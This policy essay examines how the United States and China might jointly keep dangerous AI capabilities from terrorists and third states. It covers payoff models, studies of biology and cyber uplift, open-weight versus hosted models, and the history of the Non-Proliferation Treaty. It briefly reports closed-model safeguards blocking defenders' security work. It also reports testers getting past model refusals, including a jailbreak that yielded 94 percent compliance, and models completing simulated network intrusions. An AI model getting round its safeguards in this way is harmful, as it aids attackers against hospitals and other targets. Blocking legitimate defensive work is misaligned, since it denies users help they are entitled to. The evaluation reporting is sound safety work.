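# Great-power cooperation to keep dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists and third states

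## Why rival powers might jointly deny AI capabilities to others

Rival governments sometimes work together to keep a weapon from others, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons in the 1960s, during the Cold War. The most capable AI models can help a person find and exploit software flaws or work through the biology behind a weapon, and nearly all of those models come from two rivals, the United States and China. This raises the question of whether the two can jointly keep such help from terrorists, criminals and other governments while each tries to beat the other at AI.

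The United States and China have taken some first steps. After the May 2026 summit in Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models" (Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). He also called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead over China (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). In September the two governments announced an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

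### Terms

Nonproliferation means keeping a weapon or dangerous capability from non-state actors and third states that do not yet have it. Non-state actors are people or groups not acting for a government, such as terrorist cells or criminal gangs. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State". A third state, such as North Korea or Pakistan, here means any state other than the cooperating rival powers.

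Uplift is how much more harm an attacker can cause with an AI system than without it. A model gives almost no uplift if it only repeats what a search engine would have found, however alarming its answer looks, but it may give a great deal if it gets a novice past a step where novices normally fail. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 when tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Safeguards are measures that make a model refuse or fail to help with dangerous tasks, including training, filters and account checks.

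A supplier control is a restriction that those who can provide a technology place on what they sell or give to others. It is attractive because only the suppliers have to agree, and nobody has to find, deter or negotiate with a terrorist cell.

### Where suppliers can restrict access

Suppliers can act at four places: the model's weights, hosted access, chips, and physical inputs such as synthetic DNA.

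A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them has the model. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Developers cannot recall them afterwards, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) stresses, so restrictions have to come before release. For a model that its developer means to keep private, restrictions have to prevent theft. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) adds that users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models fairly easily, and it calls the management of open-weight misuse "a shared international interest". Its contributors included staff of the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Huawei.

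A hosted model stays on the servers of its developer or a cloud company. Users send requests and get answers back, and the company can monitor what they do and cut them off. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) see an argument for hosting all advanced AI this way. Hosting keeps attackers out only to the extent that the company can distinguish them from customers.

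Chips matter because training a model takes vastly more computing power than running one. Far fewer organisations can build a frontier model than can use it, and the most advanced chips depend on lithography machines from a single company, ASML. Restricting chips therefore limits who can become a supplier, but it does much less to stop someone from using a finished model they have downloaded.

The fourth place to stop misuse is outside AI. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials, and companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers ask for. In April 2026 an International Dialogue on AI Safety in London recommended that states recognise AI-enabled biological misuse as a common threat and coordinate this screening, according to *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026). Suppliers have only the other three places to stop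 cyberattacks, because an attacker with a computer and a connection doesn't need to buy anything special.

### Why the United States and China

The United States and China are far ahead of everyone else in AI development, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by the research institute Epoch AI. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, which uses Epoch's database of notable models, finds that the two countries account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* counts about two dozen frontier laboratories across both countries. An agreement among so few suppliers is at least conceivable.

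How much Washington needs Beijing's cooperation depends on whether the aim is to restrict chips or model weights. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* attributes over 60 percent of computing capacity to the American firm Nvidia and a small but growing share to China's Huawei, and notes that one Taiwanese foundry makes most of the chips in American data centres. Washington and its partners can therefore do a lot to restrict chips without Beijing. They need its help to restrict weights, because a capable Chinese model that anyone can download defeats American companies' efforts to withhold theirs.

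The concentration may not last, either. According to Bengio and colleagues in the Singapore document, open-weight models trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months on common benchmarks. Capabilities that only the leading laboratories offer today may therefore be free to download within a year.

### The weakest-link problem

In a weakest-link problem, everyone's protection depends on the supplier with the loosest rules. The economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated this in 1983 with an imaginary circular island whose inhabitants each build a stretch of dike, so the lowest stretch determines whether everyone floods. *Suicide Terrorism and the Weakest Link* (Arce, Kovenock and Roberson, 2009) retells the story and gives a real example, the bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988. The suitcase carrying it was first screened in Malta, so the security of every later airport on the route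 depended on that check.

AI supply has the same structure. *AI risks from non-state actors* is a collection by American and Chinese participants in a Track II dialogue (talks between experts who do not formally represent their governments). In it, Chan warns of "safety arbitrage", in which attackers seek out and use the least restrictive system in either country.

These invented numbers illustrate the incentives. Suppose each power loses 3 units by closing off supply, through fewer sales, slower research and the expense of checking users. Suppose also that if either power leaves its supply open, attackers get what they need and do 10 units of harm to each. In each cell, the first number is Power A's outcome and the second is Power B's.

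| | B closes | B stays open |
|---|---|---|
| **A closes** | −3, −3 | −13, −10 |
| **A stays open** | −10, −13 | −10, −10 |

If both powers close, each loses 3 and suffers no other harm. Neither gains by opening alone, since its outcome would fall from −3 to −10. But both staying open is also stable, because a power that closes alone loses 3 on top of the 10 and ends at −13 instead of −10.

So the obstacle is trust, and we can calculate from the example how much A needs. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B closing. A's expected payoff is −3*p* − 13(1 − *p*), or −13 + 10*p*, if it closes, and −10 if it stays open. Closing is better once *p* exceeds 0.3, which is the loss from closing divided by the harm it prevents. When the feared harm is much larger than that loss, a power should be willing to close on fairly weak assurances that the other will too.

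Closing quickly becomes harder to justify as the number of suppliers grows. If A needs two other suppliers to close, and gives each an independent chance of one half, the chance that both do is only 0.25, and A should stay open. In a reply to Chan, Zheng Lefeng similarly argues that cooperation between China and the United States is necessary but far from sufficient, because attackers will go to whichever system has the weakest regulation.

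Each power would need assurance that the other was keeping its promises. Open-weight releases are public, so a rival would notice a violation the same day. Hosted models are harder to check. Outsiders can test whether one refuses dangerous requests, but they cannot see how carefully the company monitors its accounts. Michael O'Hanlon, another contributor to the collection, observes that computers and biological laboratories lack the large physical footprint that made traditional arms control easier to verify. Trust is also low to begin with. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) lists mistrust among the main obstacles to the current talks, even where experts see shared vulnerabilities.

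Still, cooperation is relatively easy in a weakest-link problem. *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler 2003) considers a harder case, in which two states decide whether to strike a terrorist group that threatens both. If either state strikes, each gains 4, but the striker also loses 6. Each state would rather let the other do it, so neither strikes. A power gains nothing from such free riding in the weakest-link example, because it cannot benefit from its rival's closed supply while leaving its own open.

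The example leaves out one benefit of closing models alone. If the rival's open models lag by some months, defenders can use that time to repair software or prepare medical countermeasures.

### When a power shelters the attackers

Harm might instead fall unequally on the two powers. Each might tolerate or protect attackers on its soil who mostly target foreigners. If their host supplied them, these attackers would harm it by only 2 and its rival by 10. A power that closes would still lose 3, and a power harmed by both groups of attackers would suffer the sum of the two harms.

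| | B closes | B stays open |
|---|---|---|
| **A closes** | −3, −3 | −13, −2 |
| **A stays open** | −2, −13 | −12, −12 |

Each power now does better by staying open, whatever the other does. If B closes, A gets −2 by staying open and −3 by closing. If B stays open, A gets −12 by staying open and −13 by closing. Both therefore stay open and get −12 each, although they would get −3 each if both closed. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and trust alone does not solve it, because a power that was certain of its rival's good faith would still do better by cheating.

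Greece is a historical example of this weak incentive. The group 17 November attacked American, NATO and other foreign targets there. From 1973 it carried out 146 attacks and murdered 22 people, and the police made their first arrests only in 2002, after an accidental explosion. Sandler explains the failure by arguing that a state that suffers little from terrorists on its soil ignores the benefit to foreigners of stopping them. *On the optimal retaliation against terrorists* (Lee and Sandler, 1989) describes a more cynical version, the "paid-rider" option, in which a state offers terrorists a safe haven in return for a pledge to attack elsewhere.

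Under these payoffs, three changes might keep a power from cheating. Cheating gains it only 1, so a penalty for cheating or a reward for closing worth more than 1 would reverse its choice. Closing would also be the better choice, whatever the rival did, if the attackers harmed their host by 4 instead of 2. Repetition helps too, because a power that cheats gains 1 once, and if its rival responds by opening for good, it then gets −12 instead of −3 in every later round. But the rival has to find out who supplied the attackers, and the cheating government has to care about later rounds. Sandler doubts the second condition because governments tend to look no further than the next election.

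Emery-Xu and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI governance in general. Shared norms and standards can achieve much of what is needed when actors only have to coordinate, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma, states or international bodies have to enforce the rules with explicit rewards and sanctions.

Indiscriminate biological harm resembles the weakest-link example. A contagious disease does not stop at the border of the country that failed to prevent its release, and neither Washington nor Beijing could expect to be spared. Cybercrime by sheltered gangs resembles the second case, because criminals can pick their victims and leave the host's companies alone. An agreement that works for biology may therefore fail for much of cybercrime, even between the same two governments. These comparisons have exceptions. A poison that does not spread can have a chosen target, and malicious code that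 copies itself may return to the country where it started. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) groups the control of computer viruses with dike building and disease control, among problems where the weaker or the better efforts count for more than the average.

### Terrorists and third states

In both examples an outsider's access is a loss to both powers. That is a reasonable assumption about terrorists. The UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia and China each hold a veto, decided in 2004 that all states must refrain from supporting non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, must outlaw such attempts, and must control exports of related materials. (The resolution does not cover cyberattacks.)

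Rival powers have less reason to deny AI to other governments than to terrorists, because each power may want some of those governments to be stronger. An ally with better AI can share the burden of defence, and a client that depends on one power's technology is less likely to side with the other. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that in September 2026 Beijing was courting the rest of the world with open-source AI while holding talks on AI with Washington.

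Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each power has a client state whose access to AI benefits its patron by 4 and harms the rival by 6. Each power ends at −2 if both supply their clients, and at −3 if both refuse, because each then loses the usual 3 from closing. Joint denial therefore leaves both worse off, and trust or verification would not change that. It becomes worthwhile only if the powers fear each other's clients more than this example assumes, or if they fear what a client might do on its own or pass on to others.

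Zheng describes the aim as restricting non-state actors' access to the most dangerous capabilities, without constraining either power's own AI development. Qi Haotian, writing in the same collection as Chan, wants cooperation to build other countries' capacity and warns against "technological exclusion". Third states may object that an arrangement run by a "club" of advanced states risks dividing the world into ranks, a complaint that *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) traces to the nuclear regime. The complaint matters in practice because denial is a weakest-link problem. A state that the leading powers shut out has a reason to build or buy its own models, and could then become the open supplier that both powers were trying to avoid.

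## What AI adds for attackers, and what open-weight models change

The payoffs above rest on the assumption that attackers gain a lot when either power leaves its supply open. Researchers have tested this for biology in experiments with novices. For cyberattacks, they have tested what models can do, and since the autumn of 2026 governments have reported a rise in real incidents.

### Biological weapons

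In the largest laboratory trial so far, AI gave beginners little measurable help. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped lab in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without classifiers, the automatic filters that normally block dangerous exchanges. The participants' tasks together simulated building a virus from its genetic sequence, but involved a virus that causes no known disease. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 without it (6.6 percent).

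The trial was too small to prove that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are consistent with anything from a small disadvantage to a doubling, but a fivefold benefit is very unlikely. The AI group tended to get further before failing and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

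AI helps novices far more when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and wrote code, and their odds of a correct answer were about four times as high with AI as without. Anthropic found a similar gap in a small trial before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with the model scored much higher.

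| Task | Without AI | With AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing the core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | Hong and colleagues |
| Growing cells in the laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% | Hong and colleagues |
| Virology troubleshooting questions | 5.1% | 27.7% | *LLM Novice Uplift* |
| Questions on human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | *LLM Novice Uplift* |
| Written acquisition plan | 25% | 63% | Anthropic |

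So an AI model's high score on a biology test is a poor guide to what a novice can do at a bench with its help. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that OpenAI's o3 had already outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write such questions in technical language, while a novice in a laboratory has to work out what to ask and notice when the answer is wrong. Manual skill also matters, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

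Active Site supplied the materials and the laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, so a real attacker would face obstacles that these novices didn't. But the models are now more than a year old, and the participants had only four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The study also left out people with laboratory skills, who are better at spotting wrong answers and may gain more from the models.

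No comparable laboratory result exists for the models of late 2026. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, examined OpenAI's newest flagship before its release in November. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable but not distinctly better at biology than earlier ones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a stronger trial result, a fivefold uplift, with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

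An agreement on biology would therefore come before firm evidence that AI lets a novice build a weapon. The argument for not waiting is that if a later trial finds a large effect, nobody can recall the open models already released.

### Cyberattacks

An attack on software needs no laboratory, so a model can do much of the work itself. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave access to a few large technology companies instead of releasing it publicly. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

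The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulation had no defenders, though, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI could therefore conclude only that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access.

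Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw in software from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, and placed Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months.

The gain in finding flaws is harder to establish. Across 21 notable organisations, newly recorded serious flaws were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had reportedly already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

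On December 1, AISI described a harder test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), using a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

Evidence from real attacks took longer to appear. In early November, British officials were warning of a coming surge, but experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being found (Martin, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using automated frameworks that security testers had originally built to probe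 their clients' systems, and running them on "cheap, capable open models" or on model access bought from illegal resellers, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026).

On December 5 the FBI added that such campaigns had hit organisations worldwide since at least October, including government and law enforcement bodies. Its notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), uses "super intelligence", the term for AI that a US executive order now prescribes. The FBI did not identify the attackers, as Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. That week, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks that involved automated AI tools.

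These reports have no control group, so they cannot measure uplift as a trial would. They may also give a skewed picture, because the current frameworks generate a lot of network activity that defenders easily notice. The NCSC saw attackers exploit no new kinds of weakness, and thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of what it saw. Attackers seem to gain fast, cheap labour that works without breaks. That still matters to a hospital or town council that has put off security fixes, since an attacker may now find in minutes a mistake that had gone unnoticed for years.

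If an agreement between Washington and Beijing restricted only open weights, attackers could still buy access to hosted models through resellers, so both governments would also have to make companies check who their customers are.

### Why safeguards last on hosted models only

Because a hosted model stays on company servers, its developer can add safeguards at any time and change them when they fail. For example, when SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the classifiers off, the model rarely refused requests for help evading DNA-order screening. Before the public release on November 17, SecureBio told OpenAI about the problem and received an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused these requests throughout.

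The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control at release. It has to rely mostly on trained refusals, which users can often remove, as AISI notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A classifier runs only if whoever operates a copy of the model chooses to run it. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (2026), the researcher Ajay Agarwal compared Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with and without a filter. One set of tests used Moonshot's own service, with its filter on, and another used the official weights on a different company's servers, with no such filter.

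Hosting a model also protects its abilities imperfectly, because rivals can collect its answers and train their own models on them. In a November report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. If the committee is right, some of the capability in Chinese open-weight models came from American companies.

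### How capable and how compliant the open models are

Open models' lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders time to prepare, has been shrinking for cyber skills. AISI found in mid-2026 that the best open models matched the cyber skills of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The leading open model at the time of the finding was GLM-5.2, from China's Zhipu AI. The gap was somewhat wider on a broader set of skills. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind the frontier in April 2026.

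Kimi K3 came out in July, and AISI and CAISI tested it together just before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the results. The table compares the model's performance on The Last Ones with AISI's earlier results.

| Model | Released | Weights | Average steps, of 32 | Complete runs, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
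| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Closed | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Closed | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Open | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Open | 17 | 1 |
| Best US models by July 2026 | – | Closed | 28.5 | 6 to 7 |

On average, Kimi K3 got about as far as Opus 4.6, which was five months older. It also completed the whole attack once, only about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. It was much further behind in exploit writing. The institutes gave it 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, and it never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code on the target. The best closed models achieved this for 20 of the 41 on average. The lag depends on the skill, so a single figure in months can overstate or understate it.

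The safeguards on these models did little to stop the testers. Kimi K3's did not prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks on simulated networks. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but the refusals did not hold up when the testers tried again. In September 2025 CAISI had reported a direct comparison. When testers used a common technique for getting around refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, and the American reference models complied with 8 percent. (The 2026 capability tests, by contrast, ran the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, so that the institutes could measure what the models were able to do.)

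Open models are also cheaper to run. A long run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker who wants to try thousands of targets may well prefer the cheapest model that is good enough, even if a closed one is better.

Less evidence has been published on open models in biology. *Red Lines*, a Center for a New American Security report that the Chinese site Huxiu (2026) published in translation, reports that the open model DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6 percent on a virology test where the human average was 22.6 percent. Given the results of Active Site's trial, that score is weak evidence of what a novice could do with the model in a laboratory.

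### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Removing texts about dangerous biology from the training data is a safeguard that can survive a model's release. The model never learns the material, so a user who strips out its refusals gains little. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Filtering the data greatly reduced the models' knowledge of biological threats without making them worse at unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to restore that knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of relevant text. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this retraining as models with safeguards added after training.

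The method has a serious gap because a filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given, for example through a search tool. Filtering would therefore hinder a novice who relies on the model for knowledge more than an attacker who already has the right documents. The models were also small by current standards, and a developer cannot apply the method to weights that are already public.

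For cyberattacks, filtering looks much less promising. Writing an exploit draws on the same understanding of code that makes a model useful to programmers, so it's hard to see what a developer could leave out.

One advantage of filtering is that rivals could check each other's compliance with an agreement without access to each other's servers or customer records. American experts could download a Chinese model and test whether the filtered knowledge is missing, and Chinese experts could do the same with an American one.

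### The case for openness

Open models have large benefits. AISI, which uses them in its own safety research, notes that an organisation can run one without sending data to the developer, adapt it to a particular task, and rely on it for years because no supplier can change or withdraw it. Businesses also value their low cost. The House committee found that Chinese open models are already widely used across the American economy, and that no American open model competes with them on price and performance. Restricting such models would therefore also hurt companies that have nothing to do with attacks.

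Some of those users are defenders. The head of Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models, told the UN Security Council that safeguards on closed models had blocked his security staff, who turned to an open Chinese model instead. Such blocks are hard to avoid because a defender checking whether a flaw is dangerous may ask for the same exploit as an attacker. Epoch AI also cites a claim by the security startup AISLE that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

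Developers could address Hugging Face's complaint by giving verified defenders access to closed models with fewer restrictions. That would help large companies first. A small firm, or a hospital in a country that neither power regards as a friend, might wait a long time for approval while attackers used whatever open model was already available. The strongest argument for delaying the release of weights applies only to the most capable models, and only while defenders are using the delay to make repairs.

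### What Chinese developers and regulators have promised

Chinese developers have made mostly voluntary promises about misuse. Zhipu AI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories pledged to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed domestic commitments that included testing their models for dangerous behaviour. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a risk management framework in July 2025 that covers biological and cyber misuse.

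Chinese regulators have also endorsed filtering. The *AI Safety Governance Framework* that a national standards committee issued in September 2024 advises developers to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training, but sets no penalties. AISI's results give some reason to doubt how much such promises achieve in practice, at least for cyberattacks. Two years after Seoul, safeguards hardly impeded its tests of Zhipu's own GLM-5.2.

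Beijing may tighten its rules on open-weight models. In July 2026 policy analysts told the *South China Morning Post* that a regulatory shift might be imminent as Chinese open models approached the frontier (Shen, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, 2026). But the House committee describes open release as a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent on China. Although the committee is not a neutral observer, its account would explain why Beijing might hesitate to restrict open release.

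If the committee is right, China would lose much more than the United States by ending open-weight releases, because the leading American companies already keep their best models on their own servers. Beijing can see that they do, so it needs little reassurance. It would have to decide whether keeping capable Chinese models from terrorists and criminals is worth losing part of its foreign market.

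## How the United States and the Soviet Union built the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 is the best-known case of enemies agreeing to deny a weapon to other countries. Washington and Moscow had to give up the option of giving nuclear weapons to their own allies, and it took them most of the 1960s. That was a bigger concession than Beijing would make by restricting open-weight AI models, which would lose it foreign users.

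### The 1963 soundings about China

At the start of 1963, only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had nuclear weapons. President John F. Kennedy expected China to follow. In January he told his National Security Council that the main purpose of the test-ban talks with Moscow was to halt or delay the Chinese programme. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified papers to show how American officials then tried to recruit the Soviet Union to that effort.

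The Soviet Union seemed a plausible partner. It had promised China a sample atomic bomb but ended its nuclear aid without delivering one, and the two governments were quarrelling. Averell Harriman, a senior American diplomat, proposed an understanding that would cover both China and West Germany, because the Soviet leadership dreaded a West German bomb. He wrote that the two powers could together compel China to stop its nuclear programme, "threatening to take out the facilities if necessary".

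Washington's proposal for a multilateral force was an obstacle to agreement with Moscow. The force, a fleet of nuclear missiles under NATO control, would give West Germany and other allies a say in nuclear decisions. When Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, raised China with the Soviet ambassador in May, the ambassador complained about the NATO force and refused to discuss China. Bundy argued that the force would restrain West Germany and so serve Soviet interests too. A Pentagon official, Arthur Barber, drew up a series of increasingly forceful joint measures, ending with American and Soviet air strikes on Chinese plants, but he thought Moscow would reject them all unless Washington dropped or changed the NATO force. Kennedy was willing to consider doing so, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected that the allies were already too deeply involved.

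In July Kennedy sent Harriman to Moscow to conclude the test ban and to find out whether the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy was considering an attack. One of his officials later remembered him musing about an "anonymous airplane", and Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) describes talk of arranging an "accidental" bombing with Moscow.

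Khrushchev wasn't interested. He told Harriman that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained", and that he could not isolate Beijing while France was also refusing to join the test ban. Burr and Richelson add that a Chinese delegation had just broken off talks in Moscow, so Khrushchev could hardly be seen plotting against a fellow socialist country. China tested its first bomb on October 16, 1964.

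Kennedy was asking Khrushchev to help coerce a country that the Soviet leadership still hoped to win back. The later treaty was easier to accept because it didn't single out any country, and its central promise was to withhold nuclear weapons from other countries, which each power could do without confronting anyone.

### From the NATO force to the treaty

At the end of 1964, President Lyndon Johnson stopped pressing the allies to accept the multilateral force, and the plan faded over the next two years. By the end of 1966, American and Soviet negotiators had largely settled the treaty's central wording, which barred nuclear states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. This ruled out a jointly controlled NATO fleet but let the United States keep its weapons in Europe under American custody.

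On August 24, 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate but identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva. They left the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it. In the negotiations that followed, other countries obtained a stronger promise of civilian nuclear technology and a new article on disarmament. The treaty opened for signature on July 1, 1968, and came into force in 1970.

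| Article | Obligation |
|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states do not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help non-nuclear states make them |
| II | Non-nuclear states do not acquire or make nuclear weapons |
| III | Non-nuclear states accept international inspection, and all parties export nuclear material and specialised equipment only under inspection |
| IV | All parties keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and those able to help others with it do so |
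| VI | All parties negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament |

The treaty made an exception for five countries, which kept their nuclear arsenals and did not have to open them to inspectors. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The two superpowers gave up the option of giving nuclear weapons to allies, and they promised to hold disarmament talks but set no deadline.

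The states without nuclear weapons gave up far more on paper than the superpowers did. They renounced the weapons and let in inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), set up in the UN system in 1957. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and, probably more important, some assurance that their neighbours would not build nuclear weapons either. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) stresses that nobody could force these states to give up the right to build a bomb, so the rules had to satisfy their core interests. Many were able to agree because a superpower already protected them.

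The treaty dealt mainly with states rather than terrorists. Article I forbids transfers of nuclear weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", which includes terrorists, but the duties on acquisition and inspection apply only to states. In 2004, a Security Council resolution on non-state actors filled part of that gap.

### Why the superpowers gained from joint denial

Some scholars see the NPT as a cartel that the strong imposed on the weak, and others see it as a voluntary bargain. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) use a game-theoretic model to argue that the treaty needed both imposition and a voluntary bargain.

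A superpower may gain by letting a client have nuclear weapons, because a stronger client makes trouble for the rival. Until well into the 1960s, according to Coe and Vaynman, both superpowers saw this advantage and so had little use for a treaty. They then learned from France and China that a nuclear-armed ally is harder to control. With less to gain from nuclear-armed clients, both superpowers could do better if neither allowed them.

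Some invented numbers (not those of the model) illustrate the change. Suppose that a power that arms its client gets a benefit *b* and harms its rival by 6, while a power that refuses loses 3 in influence and goodwill. Each power ends at *b* − 6 if both arm their clients and at −3 if both refuse, so joint refusal is better for both when *b* is less than 3. But whatever its rival does, a power gets *b* by arming its client and loses 3 by refusing, so neither will refuse on its own unless *b* is below −3.

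When *b* is between −3 and 3, the powers want an agreement, but each is tempted to break it. Each must therefore restrain its own allies and be able to see that the other is doing the same. In these terms, Coe and Vaynman claim that trouble with France and China moved *b* from above 3 into this middle range.

Coercing a determined state takes so much effort that even two superpowers cannot do it to dozens at once. Most states must therefore comply by choice, because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers to one with many. But they will do so only if they expect somebody to stop the states that try to build a bomb anyway, since a state that holds back while its neighbour builds one is worse off than before. Enforcement against a few states thus gives the rest a reason to comply, which keeps the number of states that need coercing manageable.

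The theory predicts that both superpowers will press states that refuse to join or that break the rules, and that neither will protect an offender to annoy the other. Coe and Vaynman find support for it in a data set of superpower reactions to such states. They call the arrangement "collusion" because the superpowers reached parts of it in private, sometimes disguised it, and made other states bear the burden.

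### Other explanations

*Strategies of Inhibition* (Gavin, 2015) gives more weight to American policy. It argues that the United States tried from the start of the nuclear age to slow, halt and reverse the spread of nuclear weapons, among friends as well as enemies, because it wanted protection from attack and freedom to act. In this account, cooperation with Moscow was one method alongside alliances, sanctions and threats. Unlike a theory about two superpowers, this explains why Washington kept working at nonproliferation after the Soviet Union collapsed, but it is less helpful in explaining why Moscow signed the treaty.

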